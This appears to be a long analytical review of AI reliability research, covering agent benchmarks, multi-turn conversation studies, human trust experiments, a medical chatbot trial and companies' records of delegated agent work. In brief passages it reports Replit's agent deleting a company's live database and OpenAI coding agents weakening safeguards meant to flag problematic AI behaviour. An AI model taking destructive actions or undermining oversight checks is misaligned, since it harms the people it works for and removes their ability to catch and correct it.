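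Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the difference between the benchmarks may come from feedback. In τ-bench, the simulated customer reacts to what the agent does, and a complaint is a useful clue that something has gone wrong. A GAIA question provides no such feedback.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The three agents in the table seem at first to fit this conclusion. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy almost quadrupled, while overall reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.89.

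The two scales are hard to compare, though. Claude 3 Haiku's robustness was already 0.98, so a third of the overall score had almost no room to improve. More than four-fifths of the improvement came from predictability, which the overall score measures by the Brier score alone. That score depends partly on accuracy. An agent that reported 95% confidence in every answer would get 0.28 for predictability at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.81 at GPT-5.5's, even though its confidence would not help identify wrong answers. The real scores were 0.38 and 0.84. Some of the gain in reliability may therefore come from the gain in accuracy, which would make the progress independent of accuracy even smaller than the overall score suggests. The rise in discrimination on τ-bench is better evidence that the newer agent predicts its own failures more accurately.

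Outcome consistency gives the cleanest comparison between these two agents, because their accuracies are equally far from 50%, where there is most room for mixed results. It barely changed, so the claim holds in this narrow sense. But for a designer who wants a task done every time, the more accurate agent was much more reliable. It succeeded consistently on at least 18 of the 26 tasks, compared with at most three for the other agent.

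In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. Reliability could also be improving slowly only compared with accuracy, since a straight line through their data would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to follow a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

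They also consider whether unpredictable failures would stop mattering if they became rare enough. They argue that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate, and they doubt language models are on course to reach that. The threshold is lower when a person reviews the work. A coding assistant that gets one suggestion in ten wrong can still save a programmer time, but the same failure rate is unacceptable in an agent that can delete a company's live database, as Replit's did.

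### The same request in pieces

Users also change a request by spreading it over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested the effect of this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt in an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that some melt.

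The researchers split 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation and rewording it. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces. The tested model could therefore make several attempts at a split instruction, but only one at a complete instruction.

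The researchers ran every instruction ten times in each format with 15 models, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on average when the instructions came in pieces. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score, so rewording was not the main cause. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, dividing an instruction into just two messages made results much less reliable.

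The loss varied by task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.8% to 36.3% on calling tools, but only from 54.8 to 46.2 on captions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. In a separate test with two models, translation showed no real loss when the text arrived two sentences at a time. Each new pair of sentences adds to a translation without changing what came before, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. A player who asks the innkeeper to split a bill, and then mentions that somebody has already paid for the wine, also changes the whole answer, while three unrelated questions are more like the translation task.

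### How large the drop was

Laban and Hayashi describe the drop in two ways. In their introduction, they say average performance falls from 90% to 65%, a drop of 25 percentage points, or 28% of the original score. Their headline figure of 39% is the average of the percentage losses for each model on each kind of task. Low scores have a large effect on this average. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's score for summaries fell only ten points, from 11.6 to 1.6, but that counts as a loss of 86%.

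In the full results, the average score across all the models falls from about 66 to about 39 if each kind of task counts equally. This is again a drop of roughly 25 points, but it starts much lower than 90% because even the best models score below 60 on captions and summaries. The 90% figure fits the better models on the four kinds of task that have right and wrong answers.

The researchers then divided the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. A model's aptitude on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its scores over the ten runs, or roughly its score on a good run. Its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile. When instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction grew to about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models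 could still do most of the tasks but had become much less dependable.

The definitions exaggerate this contrast. On a task with a right and a wrong answer, two successes in ten runs are enough to put the 90th percentile at 100. If a model went from ten successes to three, its measured aptitude would stay the same and its unreliability would rise from 0 to 100, though most people would say it had become worse at the task. The results still show that failure was seldom certain, so trying again was often worthwhile.

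Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received complete instructions. When the instructions were split across turns, unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also set to zero. Hardware can still cause tiny differences in a model's calculations at that setting. If one of these changes a word in an early reply, the user's next message may change too, and two runs of the same conversation then drift further apart with every turn.

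### Answering too early

Part of the explanation is that models tried to answer before they knew the full question. If a model attempts the snowball problem before the last message, it will say three hours, which is a reasonable answer for snow that doesn't melt. It then has to abandon that answer, which models often failed to do.

Laban and Hayashi checked this on programming and mathematics. Models scored 30.9 on average when they made their first attempt in the opening fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when they made it in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the problems that models first attempted late may have differed from the others. But all 15 models scored higher when their first attempt came latest than when it came earliest, even though starting early should have helped by leaving time for more attempts.

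In one conversation, the user wanted the total calories in some baked goods. Llama 3.1 8B began by describing four pastries the user had not mentioned. It kept revising these invented pastries as the user supplied the real details, and its final answer gave the calories for the blueberry muffins alone instead of the total.

Old guesses also affected correct answers. Correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from complete instructions. When models summarised documents that arrived over eight turns, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third. On five of the six kinds of task, results tended to be worse when replies were long, possibly because long replies contain more assumptions that the model can mistake for something the user said.

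People often avoid this problem by asking a question first. Laban and Hayashi cite a study of conversation logs in which people were 15 times as likely as language models to ask a follow-up question.

### Restating the request

If a model loses track of details, repeating them should help. The researchers tried two ways of doing this. In "snowball", each new message also repeated everything the user had said before. In "recap", the conversation ran as usual and a final message restated the whole request. The table gives average scores for programming, databases, tool use and mathematics.

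| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Complete, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, with a final restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating earlier pieces recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The final restatement recovered about half, but a real product can't use it in this form because its designers can't know which message will be the last.

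GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the information in a single list. After the final restatement it had exactly the same information, but scored 14 points lower. The only difference was the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, so the best remedy is to start a new one. Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, and to paste the result into a new chat. A product could do this automatically if it could tell which messages belonged to the current request.

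*SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conversation and scores each earlier user message for relevance, based on its meaning, wording and position. It then shows the model the scored history before the final answer. Compared with the ordinary split conversation, this raised average scores by up to 37.7%, with gains in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of task, and reduced unreliability in seven of them.

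The software scores relevance by comparing each message with a description of the goal, such as "Calculate and give the final numerical answer". Somebody has to write a description for each kind of task, which is easy for a maths tutor but much harder for a product whose users may ask for anything. The method also has to detect when the final turn has come. The scores are rough, too. In the paper's example, a problem about a dance class, the software labelled the message containing the actual question "uncertain".

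### Newer models that look things up

The newest models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment came out in spring 2025, so the results may not apply to current models. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) repeated the method in September 2026 with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software responds to each message by searching a collection of documents and passing what it finds to the model. Many company chatbots work this way.

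Handa and Azad split 750 questions that require several facts across multiple messages, then simulated 1.5 million conversations using seven search methods and no search. They scored answers by word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the search used everything the user had said so far, splitting the question lowered the average score by 5.1 points, or 11.7%. When it used only the latest message, the score fell by 16.3%. Unreliability, measured as before, rose by 47%, from 13.4 points to 19.7, while aptitude fell by 1.9 points.

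Some of the loss occurred in the document search, before the model had read anything. A clue such as "it was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire" makes sense in a conversation but is a poor search query. Rewriting the question as clues cut the share of relevant documents found by a traditional keyword search from 45.6% to 18.6%, even when all the clues came in one message. Search methods that first used a language model to pick out names and keywords were much less sensitive to wording.

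The rest of the loss came after the search, when the models had the facts but failed to put them together. Even when the search had found every relevant document for both the complete question and the split one, the split version scored 11.6 points lower.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest on both complete and split questions, but its score was 5.4 points lower on split ones. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points, although its unreliability nearly doubled. Llama 3.3 70B beat Gemma by 5.1 points on complete questions but only matched it on split ones. A designer who compares only scores on complete questions could therefore pick the wrong model for a chatbot.

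These losses are much smaller than 39%, but they don't show that models have improved by that much. The tasks and scoring are different, and three of the ten models, including GPT-4o-mini, were also in the 2025 experiment. Without search, which is closer to the original set-up, the loss was 17%. Handa and Azad also gave each conversation the score of its best answer, so a model's score didn't fall if it found the right answer and later dropped it. To measure progress, someone would have to give the original 600 instructions to the leading models of late 2026.

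Restating the request worked better here than in the original experiment. It could remove the whole loss for search methods that pick out names and keywords first, and it removed part of the loss for the others. A designer who controls both the search and the conversation therefore has more ways to fix the problem.

### Simulated users

Simulating the user makes it possible to run a million conversations, but a simulated user differs from a person in several ways. It knows everything the task requires from the start, reveals the details steadily, never contradicts itself and never gives up. Laban and Hayashi inspected 200 conversations and found that the simulation's mistakes had put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of them. This shows that the simulation worked as intended, but not that people behave the same way.

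Laban and Hayashi argue that their results probably understate the problem, because real users are vaguer and sometimes never supply a missing detail. But the results may also overstate it, because people often say more in their first message than "How long before Jay's ready?" In a study they cite, people who had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window included all of it 34% of the time. Laban and Hayashi also didn't warn the models that the request might be incomplete or encourage them to ask questions, as a designer easily could.

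The simulated user also doesn't argue. If the model says three hours, the simulated user moves on to its next piece of information. A real person who knows that the snowballs are melting might object at once and tell the model why its answer was wrong. Or the person might believe the answer and close the chat. Only trials with real users can show how often each happens. All the tasks in both experiments also had answers that a program could score, so neither experiment shows whether an innkeeper's storytelling suffers similarly over a long evening.

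## Experiments with people: can they tell which requests will succeed?

An uneven model would cause little trouble if people gave it only the requests it could handle. Real users have more information than Gans's blind user, who has to rely on a tool for everything or for nothing. They can read the request, remember how the model handled earlier ones, and look over the answer. Several experiments show how much this helps.

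### Consultants with GPT-4

The best-known experiment is still the one that gave the jagged frontier its name. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a firm that accepts about 1% of applicants. After a warm-up task without AI, each consultant worked under one of three randomly assigned conditions: without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after receiving training videos and documents on how to use it effectively. The consultants had a reason to try, because a poor result could affect their annual bonus.

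About half of them planned the launch of a new shoe for a neglected market. This involved 18 tasks, such as listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 could produce good work on such tasks from simple prompts.

The other half worked on a case like those BCG uses in job interviews. Using notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data on the company's brands, they had to tell the chief executive which brand had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers chose this case because people would do well at it, while GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion from the instructions and documents alone.

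| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe launch: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe launch: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe launch: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: persuasiveness, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

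On the shoe launch, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Those in the bottom half on the warm-up gained most, but the top half gained too. People with experience in footwear design later regraded all 18 tasks without knowing who had used AI, and their grades showed an even larger improvement.

On the brand case, the share of wrong recommendations rose by 19 percentage points on average with GPT-4, from about 16% to 35%. The researchers had picked the case because they expected GPT-4 to fail on it, but consultants were free to ignore the model. Some followed it anyway, though most did not. If GPT-4 never corrected anyone who would otherwise have been wrong, it misled about 23% of those who would otherwise have been right.

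The wrong answers were also hard for readers to spot. Other BCG consultants and business students graded how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was correct. Wrong recommendations from consultants with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, while correct ones from consultants without it scored about 6. A chief executive who judged the advice by how persuasive it was would often have preferred the wrong brand.

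Training slightly improved the quality of the shoe plans, but on the brand case the trained group did about 11 points worse than the group that had GPT-4 without training. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The trained consultants also finished the case about five minutes sooner, perhaps because training made them more willing to rely on the tool.

A single case can't show how often consultants meet tasks like this in their work. The consultants also weren't asked where they expected GPT-4 to succeed. Nobody worked on both the shoe launch and the brand case, so we don't know whether the same person would have trusted the model with one and not the other. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect new models to bring more tasks inside the frontier, and a current model may well solve the brand case. The result is better evidence about people than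 about AI. Professionals working on a familiar kind of problem, with the documents in front of them, often failed to notice the model's mistakes.

### What people infer from one answer

Users of an open-ended product see a model answer a few requests and have to guess how it will handle the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

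With randomly chosen pairs of questions, people usually didn't change their estimate, so the team concentrated on pairs likely to change it. People's inferences follow a pattern, since BERT, a small language model trained on these judgements, could predict from the text which pairs would change people's minds, with an AUROC of 0.81. By BERT's estimates, a wrong answer changes someone's mind 46% of the time and a right answer 32%.

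These inferences sometimes fail badly. In one puzzle, players in a football match swap positions, and the model has to give each player's final position. Llama-2 70B solved one version and failed another with almost the same wording. People who saw its correct answer became more confident that it would solve the version it failed.

Such mistakes can make a better model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose users correctly conclude that the first model can do only arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do any mathematics. If they then ask the first only arithmetic questions and the second equal numbers of all three kinds, the first will get every answer right and the second will get a third of them wrong.

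To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them from 0 to 1 on how well people's expectations matched the models' results, using BERT to simulate the people. When wrong answers counted as much as right ones, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379. The researchers conclude that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

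The evidence for a reversal is weak, because the difference of 0.013 comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions and could easily be chance. The score also averages people's beliefs without working out which questions they would actually give to a model. Because it weights wrong answers so heavily, it mostly measures how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it went on to fail. People put the chance of success on those questions at roughly 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. There is better evidence that GPT-4's large lead disappeared because people foresaw its failures no better than those of Alpaca, a much weaker model.

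The survey's design partly explains why. It didn't name any model, so people couldn't have different expectations for GPT-4 and Alpaca. A stronger model gets the first question right more often, and each right answer tends to raise people's expectations for related questions, including those the model will get wrong. Participants also saw only one answer each time, whereas a regular user sees hundreds.

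### Expecting machines to find the same things hard

To explain the pattern in people's guesses, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI as they would a person, by assuming that it has a general level of ability and finds the same tasks hard as people do. The paper calls this human projection.

This way of judging works well with people. Suppose a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong pupils get an easy problem right 98% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time, while weak pupils manage 80% and 20%. Failing the easy problem lowers the chance that the pupil is strong from 50% to 9%, while failing the hard one lowers it only to 33%. Solving the easy problem raises it to 55%, and solving the hard one raises it to 75%. A teacher is therefore right to give the most weight to failures on easy problems and successes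 on hard ones. The Rasch model, which researchers use to rank coding agents, works the same way.

The reasoning fails if different things are hard for the machine than for people. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 problems from an international school mathematics test to the 2023 version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard.

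They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's chance of solving various problems. The average prediction was about 90% for the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. People overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. A separate group predicted how other people would do, and their averages were 85% and 30%. People therefore assumed that problems that are hard for humans would also be harder for ChatGPT, but that it would do better on them than a person would.

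Next, participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and revised their prediction for another. Seeing it solve one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 points more than seeing it solve one of the easiest. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one. Neither difference was justified, because how hard a problem was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

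Experience with a tool might correct such beliefs, so another experiment gave people 60 rounds of practice. In each round, they chose whether an AI or a random person should attempt a mathematics problem, then saw whether the one they chose had solved it. Blue borders marked problems that were easy for people (78% solved), and green borders marked hard ones (23% solved). The AI solved 66% of each kind. Participants then decided who should attempt ten more problems of each colour.

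The best choice was to give the AI only the green problems. Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. Others met it as a "black box" with no human traits. With Morgan, 55% made the best choice and 34% gave the AI every problem. With the black box, the figures were 73% and 15%.

This result comes from only 117 participants. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced the share of people who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who chose best. Dreyfuss and Raux think many had misjudged which problems people find hard, so for the second sample they labelled the colours as grade-school and high-school problems. Participants also lost little by giving the AI everything, which would solve 13.2 of the final 20 problems on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for giving everything to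 people.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will never settle on using it for only one of the two kinds of problem. Most participants did settle on one kind, so their projection must be partial. People can therefore learn where a tool is weak if somebody has sorted the tasks for them, but nobody sorts players' questions to the innkeeper into blue and green. The innkeeper also has a name, a trade and opinions, so he invites projection at least as much as Morgan does.

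### Mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children on the website ParentData. Dewey is mostly accurate but sometimes misunderstands a question. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat and an answer about brands of baby food are equally useless. But a person could have made the first mistake, while the second is much stranger.

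The researchers collected pairs of real conversations in which parents had asked Dewey the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers, but one answer was a more reasonable mistake than the other. They showed the reasonable mistakes to 451 current or expecting parents and the strange ones to 454. The strange mistakes reduced trust in Dewey by 75% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable mistakes. Only about 6 parents (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use Dewey, so the evidence on actual use is limited.

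These parents may have been too harsh. A strange mistake by a human adviser suggests serious confusion, but Dewey could make the same mistake and still answer most questions well. People can therefore trust a model too little as well as too much, and a designer may lose users over rare failures that look absurd.

### An experiment in which easy errors mattered little

If people judge AI by human standards, errors on easy tasks should put them off more than errors on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment at Microsoft Research with 577 American adults. The researchers expected to find this effect but didn't.

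Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with a fork. The researchers controlled the results so that each person saw one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants then received some money and bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, it makes sense for participants to bid exactly what a chance to use the tool is worth to them.

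Seeing more errors lowered people's bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. People bid 23 cents after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing errors on hard ones. The reported difference, after rounding, was one cent and was not statistically significant.

This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, but the experiments differ in ways that could account for much of the disagreement.

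Dreyfuss and Raux asked the participants in their first experiment what they believed, while Anthis and colleagues mainly measured what people would pay. Anthis and colleagues also asked about beliefs, in a questionnaire before and after the experiment. In those answers, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's opinion of AI's usefulness more than errors on hard ones, so people may think less of a tool but continue to use it as much as before.

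Bids were also not very sensitive to errors. Someone who expected the error rates from the demonstration to continue, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents after one, three and five errors. Actual bids fell by 6 cents between one error and five, instead of 20, perhaps because participants had to write their own prompts and were unsure of their own skill as well as the tool's. Since a fivefold increase in errors changed bids so little, a subtler effect would be hard to detect. The results are compatible with a penalty of up to about three cents for errors on easy diagrams, which is as much as bids fell for every two additional errors.

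The studies also differed in the tasks that people had to predict. Dreyfuss and Raux always asked about a hard problem after showing one result. Anthis and colleagues averaged the bids for easy, medium and hard diagrams. A participant who noticed that the tool failed only on easy diagrams could sensibly have bid less for those and more for hard ones, leaving the average unchanged. People may therefore have reacted to the kind of error in a way that the main comparison could not detect.

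Anthis and colleagues stress how easy the pattern was to see. Participants watched ten attempts in order of difficulty, or the reverse, and then read a summary. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users respond both to whether a tool's failures fit their expectations and to how clearly they can see where it fails. In this experiment, the boundary between success and failure was equally clear whether the tool failed on simple or complex diagrams. The researchers expect a pattern that is hard to see to reduce use more than one that is merely unlike a person's, but they have not yet tested this.

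Familiarity with AI may matter too. People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. After five easy errors, they also bid 9 cents less than people who followed the subject at least weekly. These results come from an exploratory analysis of small groups, so they need to be replicated. But people who have heard about AI's odd failures would plausibly be less surprised to see some, and fewer people had heard about them in 2023, when Dreyfuss and Raux ran their first experiment.

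Both results can therefore be right. People start by judging AI as they would a person, but they can learn not to when its failures follow a clear pattern. This is harder to learn from an open-ended product, because users don't see its failures in order of difficulty or get a summary of them at the end.

### The public and medical chatbots

In the prediction experiments, researchers chose the questions and results that participants saw. In a real conversation, users must also decide what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) tested both in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

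Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of everyday medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant read one or two of the descriptions, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before replying. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home. For most, this was a search engine or a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's.

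Given the descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. When people used the same models, at most 34.5% of answers in any of the three groups named a relevant condition, and at most 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group, which was not given a model, chose the right course of action about as often as these groups, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

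In the transcripts of conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, compared with 95% when they had the full description. This drop of roughly 26 percentage points occurred because the right information never reached the model or the model misread it. People then included a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had mentioned one.

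The second loss bears on whether people can tell good answers from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34% correct, so participants' own judgement added very little.

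The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little room to suggest anything else. One user, when asked to explain their choices, said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But another deliberately held back a detail and later used it to test the model's suggestions, and others got a conversation back on track after the model made a mistake.

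The models also made errors. One conversation included advice to call part of an American phone number and then Australia's emergency number, although the trial took place in the UK. In the most serious example, two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither user could have known from a single reply that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

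### Tests that missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 medical licensing benchmark questions on the same conditions as the ten descriptions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer.

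Simulated patients were not much better at predicting how people would do. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with the same descriptions and questions as the human participants. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the results for people. The simulated patients were also too alike. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and description, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which descriptions would lead people to the right course of action, and did not predict which would lead people to name a relevant condition. This is a reason to be cautious about the simulated conversations in multi-turn tests too.

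The trial has limits. Participants were reading about an illness they didn't have, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or think less clearly. The conditions were common, and an ordinary web search works well for those, so a chatbot might add more when an illness is rare. The participants used the models between August and October 2024, and none of the three was a reasoning model. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

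A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, instead of waiting for the patient to mention them. The second loss may be harder to reduce by improving the model's medical knowledge alone. Someone who receives two or three plausible suggestions still has to choose among them, and they asked because they lacked the knowledge to do so.

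## Records of deployed systems: where models succeed in real work

Records of deployed systems cover work that people actually wanted done. Benchmark tasks, by contrast, are chosen for a test, and participants in the medical trial read about illnesses they didn't have. The most detailed records come from AI companies, whose researchers hand tasks to agents all day. Few users are better placed to judge an agent's work, so these records show what agents achieve under favourable conditions.

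### OpenAI's research agents

The fullest recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimated how long each delegated task would take a person and how often agents finished it without human intervention. For tasks of two to four hours, the estimated share finished without intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

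Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Serving code can be run and timed, so the low rate doesn't fit the idea that models do well wherever a program can check the result.

According to the summary of a TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026), agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That figure counts every task outside the 25% as a failure, but an agent may have finished some of them after a researcher stepped in.

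### How OpenAI judged success

An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), explains more of the method. An AI agent classified tasks by whether they had succeeded, which it could do only where it found evidence of the outcome. OpenAI left uncertain cases out of its graphs.

Leaving out unclear cases can change the reported success rate considerably. Suppose a classifier finds 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 unclear cases. The published success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Code that runs today but turns out to be faulty next month may also count as a success.

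An agent can also do damage while completing a task. EconoTimes mentions a separate October incident report in which OpenAI said that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

According to the September report, more than half of agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had also involved at least one human intervention. So when OpenAI announced in the same report that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, it specified that the intern works under human direction.

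Combining the two reports' figures gives only a rough estimate, because they cover different months and OpenAI updated its method between them. But if 35 tasks in 100 succeed without help, and at least as many succeed with it, researchers and agents together finish at least 70. The agents may therefore be very useful to a researcher who is at her desk anyway, but they are much less useful to someone who wants to leave a task running overnight.

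OpenAI's staff seem to find the agents useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical. People OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

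### When researchers change what they delegate

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not come entirely from better models. As a simplified example, suppose half the tasks are monitoring, where the model succeeds 79% of the time, and half are serving code, where it succeeds 25% of the time. The average is 52%. If researchers cut serving code to 30% of the tasks, the average rises to 63% with the same model.

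The average success rate can also fall while the model improves. If agents got five percentage points better at both kinds of work and researchers responded by making serving code 70% of what they delegated, the average would drop to 46%.

OpenAI's records show signs of both effects. Between January and August, the use of agents for monitoring and technical help grew notably, and agents later did best at monitoring. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks. Comparing tasks of the same estimated length removes part of this problem, though a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour serving job are still grouped together.

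High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output throughout, so the records contain little evidence of how well agents would do it. Researchers may have tried delegating it and been disappointed, or they may never have tried. A success rate for delegated tasks doesn't measure how well agents would do the tasks that users chose not to delegate.

### Google and Anthropic count other things

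In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components were being automated. The news site Decrypt reported that month that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Agents wrote most of Google's production code, but a person had to review each change before it went in, according to a passage quoted in the Chinese news report *布林谈Gemini 4* (凤凰网, 2026).

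The gap between the remaining 12% of code changes and OpenAI's 46% doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are four times as good. Google's figure doesn't separate code changes by how long they would take a person, which could be five minutes or a week. A human contribution is also weak evidence that the agent would have failed without it, since an engineer may step in to save time or because she has changed her mind.

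Anthropic uses a third measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights each task by the human working time it represents. Claude produced some of the ratings. Anthropic's 26% could include a task on which a researcher corrected Claude twice, which OpenAI's 46% would exclude.

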